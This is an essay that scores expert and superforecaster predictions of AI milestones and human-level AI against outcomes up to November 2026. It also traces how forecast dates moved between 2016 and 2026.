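AI had reached at least 13 milestones by mid-2026: the 11 on Alexander's list, the Putnam competition and the race. The number is probably higher, because no one seems to have rescored the others since 2023. The rest include translating as well as an amateur who knows both languages, reading a text aloud like a voice actor, and answering a bank's telephones, and today's systems can probably do at least some of these. A total between 13 and 18 would fit the forecasts well.

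The experts may have predicted the total well without knowing which milestones would come first. Of the 20 they thought likely within ten years, nine (45%) are known to have been reached in time, compared with four (33%) of the 12 they thought unlikely. That is a small gap for groups that should have differed widely, though it would grow if more of the unscored tasks turned out to be feasible.

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 70% to something that happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, based on which milestones had been met by February 2023.

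Levermore then recalculated the score with the forecasts shifted. It would have been about 0.27 if the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, so their general sense of the pace was about right. When he shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31, and he concluded that the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest.

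The experts did almost no better, however, than someone who had given all 32 milestones the same 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22 and expected about nine successes by then, the same number that Levermore estimated the experts expected. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to the experts, because he rounded most of their probabilities down to the nearest of the three that the survey used. For example, a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% after five and a half years.

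Even a skilled group could easily have predicted the wrong total. If the milestones were independent, luck alone would typically move the count by two or three in either direction. But one advance can complete several milestones at once (the judges Alexander relied on credited ChatGPT with five), so the 32 milestones provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would. When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, the new respondents predicted that some things AI could already do were still several years away, which is another reason to suspect that the 2016 group was partly lucky.

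### Where the forecasts were too early and too late

Levermore concluded in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The conclusion about writing and coding has held up. Survey respondents expected AI to write Python code in 8.2 years, and it took about five. The essay took about seven years instead of 9.6, and speech transcription about six instead of 7.8. The forecasts were off by two or three years, for milestones that could have been decades away.

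The errors were far larger in mathematics. The Putnam result was forecast to take 33.8 years and took less than ten. Alexander noticed that respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty, and that they did much the same when the survey was repeated six years later. His explanation, which would cover the Putnam error, is that "fifty years" may have meant little more than "very hard". People find the Putnam competition much harder than folding a shirt, and the experts seem to have assumed that it would also be much harder to automate.

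The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, however. A forecast of 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if it was too late, just as only predictions that were too early could fail before AI arrived. The other long-range milestones might still take as long as the experts thought. But only three milestones had expected dates more than thirty years away, and AI has reached one and done most of another. Respondents who gave probabilities had put the chance of reaching each of these two by 2026 at 5%. The same advances led to both, so they amount to one large surprise rather than two.

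Progress in robotics has been uneven. The race came about two years before the combined forecast, while the laundry and LEGO milestones were already overdue, or about to be, when Levermore scored them. Those two may have been harder because they require skilled hands. A running robot has to keep its balance and follow a road, while one that folds clothes has to handle soft objects that lie differently each time. Bill Gates's predictions of January 2015 also had mixed results. He was right that computers would be very good at understanding and translating speech within ten years, but robots that pick fruit or move hospital patients were still far from common when the ten years were up.

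The game-playing milestones were reached more slowly, for reasons that had little to do with AI's ability to win. Of the seven, only poker had been reached by February 2023. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of professionals that included a World Series of Poker champion. Four of the other six limited how much a machine could practise or what it could know beforehand. One required it to learn half of the Atari games in twenty minutes, and another to learn an unfamiliar computer game in under ten. Researchers made most of their progress by giving machines more practice and more data, which these rules did not allow.

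Angry Birds remains the clearest failed prediction. Respondents gave it the earliest date of all, and by Alexander's count it was the only milestone to have missed the experts' 90% date by 2023. No large company needs a machine that plays Angry Birds well, so the task may well have become feasible without anyone demonstrating it, in which case the experts were less wrong than they appear in the table.

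### The forecast for AI researchers

The experts surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI research to be among the last jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 80 years (by 2096) among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 years (by 2125) among those who had studied in Asia, and 124 years (by 2140) among those who had studied in North America. The same three groups expected machines to match surgeons within 31 to 46 years.

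The answers again depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. According to AI Impacts, the median answer among those asked for years was 50 years for a 50% chance. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answers were 0% within ten years, 1% within twenty and 10% within fifty.

Ten years later AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and writing code was a large part of a junior researcher's work in 2016. AI has also begun to do work that calls for judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so only the choice of experiments and the conclusions differed. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. By the paper's measure, models' efficiency had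 doubled about every three months since December 2025.

There is no agreed figure for the share of AI research that machines now do, and neither the lines of code nor the eight tasks measure it. The labs still rely on people to decide which questions are worth asking and whether to trust the answers, so the full job has not been automated and the forecast has not failed. But its 1% chance by 2036 looks much too low, and anyone who still defends 2096 would have to explain which part of the job will take another seventy years.

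AI Impacts warns against concluding from the 43 years for mathematical research and the 80 to 124 for AI researchers that the experts thought their own subject twice as hard as mathematics. Proving theorems is one task, while an occupation includes everything its members do, and respondents judged the two in separate sets of questions. The survey also found that people gave much later dates when thinking about occupations.

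### Whether human-level AI exists yet

The dates by which experts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have all passed. They fell between 2020 and 2024 in the four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled, and in 2025 in the combined forecast of the 2016 survey.

HLMI did not exist on any of these dates, even by the looser 2012 definition, which covers most professions rather than all. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

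Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

The 41.3% score overstates how close AI is to doing most professions. The index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely and deliver as a file, so it leaves out nurses, cooks, electricians and everyone else who works with their hands or in person. Someone also has to define each project in advance, whereas in many jobs working out what needs doing is a large part of the work.

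In another way, the score understates how well the models compare with people. A second human professional would not score 100% either, since some of their work would be worse than the original, so a model could equal people on this kind of project with a lower score. Even so, the best model fell short on most of the projects, in the part of the economy that suits it best. That is good evidence that HLMI did not exist in November 2026 by the 2012 definition, and it rules out HLMI by the stricter 2016 one.

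When a 10% date passes without HLMI, we learn almost nothing about how good the forecast was, because nine in ten such dates should pass that way if forecasters are well calibrated. Suppose one person gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, another gave it 60%, and a sceptic gave it 1%, and that all three seemed equally credible at the start. It did not arrive, an outcome to which they had given chances of 90%, 40% and 99%. The first person is now a little more than twice as credible as the second, but the sceptic is only about 1.1 times as credible as the first. The last few years are therefore evidence against people who were confident of an early arrival, but they hardly help us choose between the typical expert and the doubters.

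A few people made firm predictions. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories wrongly predicted HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Luke Muehlhauser was confident that it would not come within ten years of his October 2015 study. He was plainly right, since the Remote Labor Index appeared with its score of 2.5% in the month the ten years ended. Elon Musk warned in November 2014 that AI would create a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within ten years at most. His warning can't be scored, because he never defined the danger and a risk may exist without anything happening.

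### Superintelligence within ten years

None of the 80 AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years. They were right, as it had not arrived by March 2026.

The results later that year do not change the verdict, because superintelligence has to surpass people in practically every field, and the newest models still failed to match ordinary professionals on most of the freelance projects in the index. An AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has surpassed nearly every living mathematician in at least part of the subject, a far greater achievement than winning at chess.

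The Fellows deserve only modest credit, because almost everyone else agreed with them. The answers in Müller and Bostrom's poll implied only about a 6% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and so even less by 2026. The next answer, "10 to 25 years", covers March 2026 to March 2041, so a more informative test has just begun. Six of the 80 Fellows chose that answer. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" and the 20 who chose "never" will be wrong if superintelligence arrives in that period.

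## How expected dates moved from 2016 to 2026

Later forecasters had more evidence, so changes in their dates give some idea of whether the earlier dates were too soon or too late, even though nobody can yet score a 50% date of 2040 or 2061. Surveyed researchers barely changed their dates between 2016 and 2022, then moved them thirteen years earlier in 2023. By November 2026, some forecasters expected superhuman AI within about two years.

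### The expert surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Researchers surveyed machine-learning authors about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) three more times in the seven years after 2016. The combined forecasts were:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
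| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The 2019 survey, by Zhang and colleagues, used a less demanding definition of HLMI, so only the other three dates are directly comparable. Grace and colleagues now give the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labour as 2136, two years earlier than they first reported.

When a forecast date stays the same for six years, opinion has moved slightly towards an earlier arrival. The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a chance of about 7% by mid-2022 and 10% by 2025. HLMI had not arrived by mid-2022, so someone who had learned nothing else since 2016 would rule out the years that had passed and keep the rest of the curve. That would move the date with a 50% chance to about 2064, but the 2022 respondents gave 2060.

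Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, to see whether they had changed their minds. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. As a group, the 49 had originally given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, and three years later they moved that date to 2076. The passing of time explains only about two of those 14 years. They may have become more doubtful, but the change was not statistically significant.

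The new respondents in 2019 expected some narrow achievements much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 when the 2016 answers are combined in the same way. Zhang and colleagues thought recent advances in language models might be the reason. The new respondents' date for HLMI, however, was almost the same as in 2016.

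The large change came between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues closed the 2022 survey in early August, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and asked the same question again in October 2023. They added authors from four more conferences and journals, who gave much the same answers as authors from the original two. Among respondents who named years, the change was far too large to be due to chance. Asking for probabilities instead produces later dates, but even the respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, sooner than the whole sample had in 2022.

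However, the new date, like the old one, depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named years put the 50% point in 2040, while the other question format gave 2057. That 17-year gap was larger than the 13-year shift in opinion. The expected date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116.

The expected dates for individual tasks moved less. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 became earlier and 11 became later, with an average change of one year. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Part of the reason may be that respondents cannot forecast a date in the past. If respondents in 2016 expected a task to be done by 2022, and respondents in 2023 believed it still hadn't been, the date had to move later, even if recent progress had impressed them.

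Opinion about the step from HLMI to superintelligence changed little. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, and the chance within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%. With the newer answers, the two-step calculation used earlier gives about a 14% chance of superintelligence by 2047, compared with 10% with the 2016 answers.

Grace ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and more than 1,000 researchers answered. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent thought AI would not solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics until about 2054. An example of such a problem is any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2023 the combined forecast for the same milestone had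 been 2050, though the two figures may come from different ways of combining answers. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, that November. There is no sign that researchers expected these results even two years beforehand.

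### Expert panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, company leaders and others every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. To count as AGI in its question, a commercially available system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

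The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

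The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. When that chance is included, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the probability within the other 80% reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between 50%, dated 2050, and 75%, dated 2065, so the experts' overall 50% date is about 2058. This is barely earlier than the date from the 2016 survey, although the definitions differ.

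The same people have revised their views only slowly. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked them to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

AI was advancing faster than the panel expected. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours 24 minutes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

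Superforecasters had forecast slow progress before. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022 they gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date at the time for a weaker form of AGI was 2028. Neither forecast has come due. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It, and AI achieved it in July 2025.

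Todd, who is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he thought it would have been better to read their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd himself mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

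Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favors a view he already held. He also relied largely on benchmarks, where AI tends to improve fastest. The cautious forecasters did better on wider effects, because most correctly expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The earliest dates now come from small groups that forecast AI full-time or nearly so. The best known is the AI Futures Project, whose members have moved their dates both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their 50% dates were later.

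Expected dates moved later still for a while. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a revision that put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%.

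In 2026 the expected dates moved earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he saw a 50% chance of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By that he means an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

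The sharp change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A speed-up of this kind could start an intelligence explosion.

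All the forecasters who contributed to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They checked the 2027 date with several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

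Sentinel, another forecasting group, had asked its members when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe. Sentinel listed the dates by which each member saw a 50% chance of this as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the median was 2031. In November 2026 the group moved its date to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

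### People who changed their dates and people who did not

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known revision. In 2015 he told Bostrom that AI would come no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away.

In early 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hoped for major progress towards general AI within decades. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, by April 2025 he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting AGI within five years. The later forecast is more precise but not necessarily earlier, since 2030 is within decades of 2016.

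Elon Musk made a firmer prediction after his 2014 warning. In late 2024, he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. He was wrong on any ordinary reading, since two months before that deadline the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has about a year left to come true.

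These executives know what their laboratories are about to release, and they also need to raise money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had examined famous AI predictions with Armstrong and Sotala, told Fortune (2025) that AGI deserved serious planning even if it came much later than Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected.

Some informed people still expect a long wait. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that the wait will be several decades. Someone with this view may expect AI to do well on benchmarks but think that high scores are weak evidence of how close machines are to doing whole jobs. Rapid progress on benchmarks would then be no reason to change the forecast, and the disagreement would last until AI either takes over those jobs or fails to.

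### Which earlier groups now look closest

The AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the lay readers in Walsh's gave earlier dates than mainstream AI researchers did. Most forecasters have recently moved to earlier dates, but whether that makes the attendees and lay readers look right depends on which current forecast one compares them with.

The next table compares five groups with three current or recent dates: 2028 (the middle of the AI Futures Project's range), 2047 (the 2023 survey) and 2058 (the Forecasting Research Institute's experts).

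| Group | 50% date | Compared with 2028 | Compared with 2047 | Compared with 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2018 | 2026 | 2 years early | 21 early | 32 early |
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | 2039 | 11 late | 8 early | 19 early |
| AGI conference attendees, 2012 | 2040 | 12 late | 7 early | 18 early |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 2050 | 22 late | 3 late | 8 early |
| Machine-learning authors, 2016 | 2061 | 33 late | 14 late | 3 late |

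The public's forecast is the most accurate if 2028 is right, the most-cited authors' if 2047 is right, and the machine-learning authors' if 2058 is right. Among individuals, Shane Legg (2028) and Ray Kurzweil (2029) would be almost exactly right if the date is 2028. Differing definitions make these comparisons imprecise, but the readers, the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors all answered the same question about HLMI, so wording doesn't explain the order among those three.

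If the earliest date is right, the AGI attendees would deserve some credit for taking general intelligence seriously when most of the field did not. They may also have been right about what follows, since they gave superintelligence a much higher chance than other groups did of arriving within thirty years of HLMI. It is less clear that they understood how AI would get there. Nearly half of them named whole brain emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, but progress since then has come from neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. If they got the year right for the wrong reason, they were partly lucky, and they had also chosen to attend a meeting about building such machines.

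There is even less reason to think the public had insight. The Americans surveyed in 2018 may not have held firm views. If the public understood AI's pace better than experts then, it should still have done so in 2026, even with different respondents and more specific questions that were easier to check. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Todd also found that the public expected some of the slowest progress.

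There is stronger evidence of insight among people who forecast early dates today than among the attendees of the 2012 AGI conference. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, and the faster forecasts have generally been more accurate. Nobody collected enough short-term predictions from the 2012 attendees to test them in the same way.

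### The danger of using new forecasts as an answer key

All these comparisons test one forecast against another. In 2022, that would have led to a very confident and possibly mistaken verdict. The newest survey's date was then 2060, so the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 would have looked almost perfect and the AGI attendees twenty years too early. Fifteen months later, the 2023 survey would have reduced the AGI attendees' apparent error to seven years, though no machine had yet met the definition of HLMI.

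Current forecasters may also share an error. They read one another's work, use the same few benchmarks and depend on the same companies for information about how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the largest influence on their new dates. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, much of the change in dates would have to be reversed, even if many forecasters had accepted the figure.

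Lifland and colleagues' own earlier work is a reason for caution about the new estimate. In August 2026, even the version of their model with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November. Either the model or the new estimate could be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at 4% and thinks METR would publish such an estimate with 80% probability if the speed-up were real and 10% if it were not. The chance that the speed-up is real and METR publishes the estimate is then 3.2%, and the chance that it is not real and METR still publishes the estimate is 9.6%, so seeing the estimate raises the chance of a real speed-up to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and they concluded that their model had been wrong, though they had not settled why.

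Expert surveys have common errors too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that optimists may be over-represented and that wording strongly affects the answers. It also cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came in 2026. The experts were asked only about 2040, so their answers don't show whether even the more confident quarter expected such results so soon.

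Errors like that one are stronger evidence than any revised date because they concern things that have already happened. Recent forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, coding and the length of tasks it can complete. This makes it more likely that the late dates given in 2016 were also too late, but not by any known amount, since physical work and the less measurable parts of office jobs may take far longer. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI researchers can be checked at the end of 2027.
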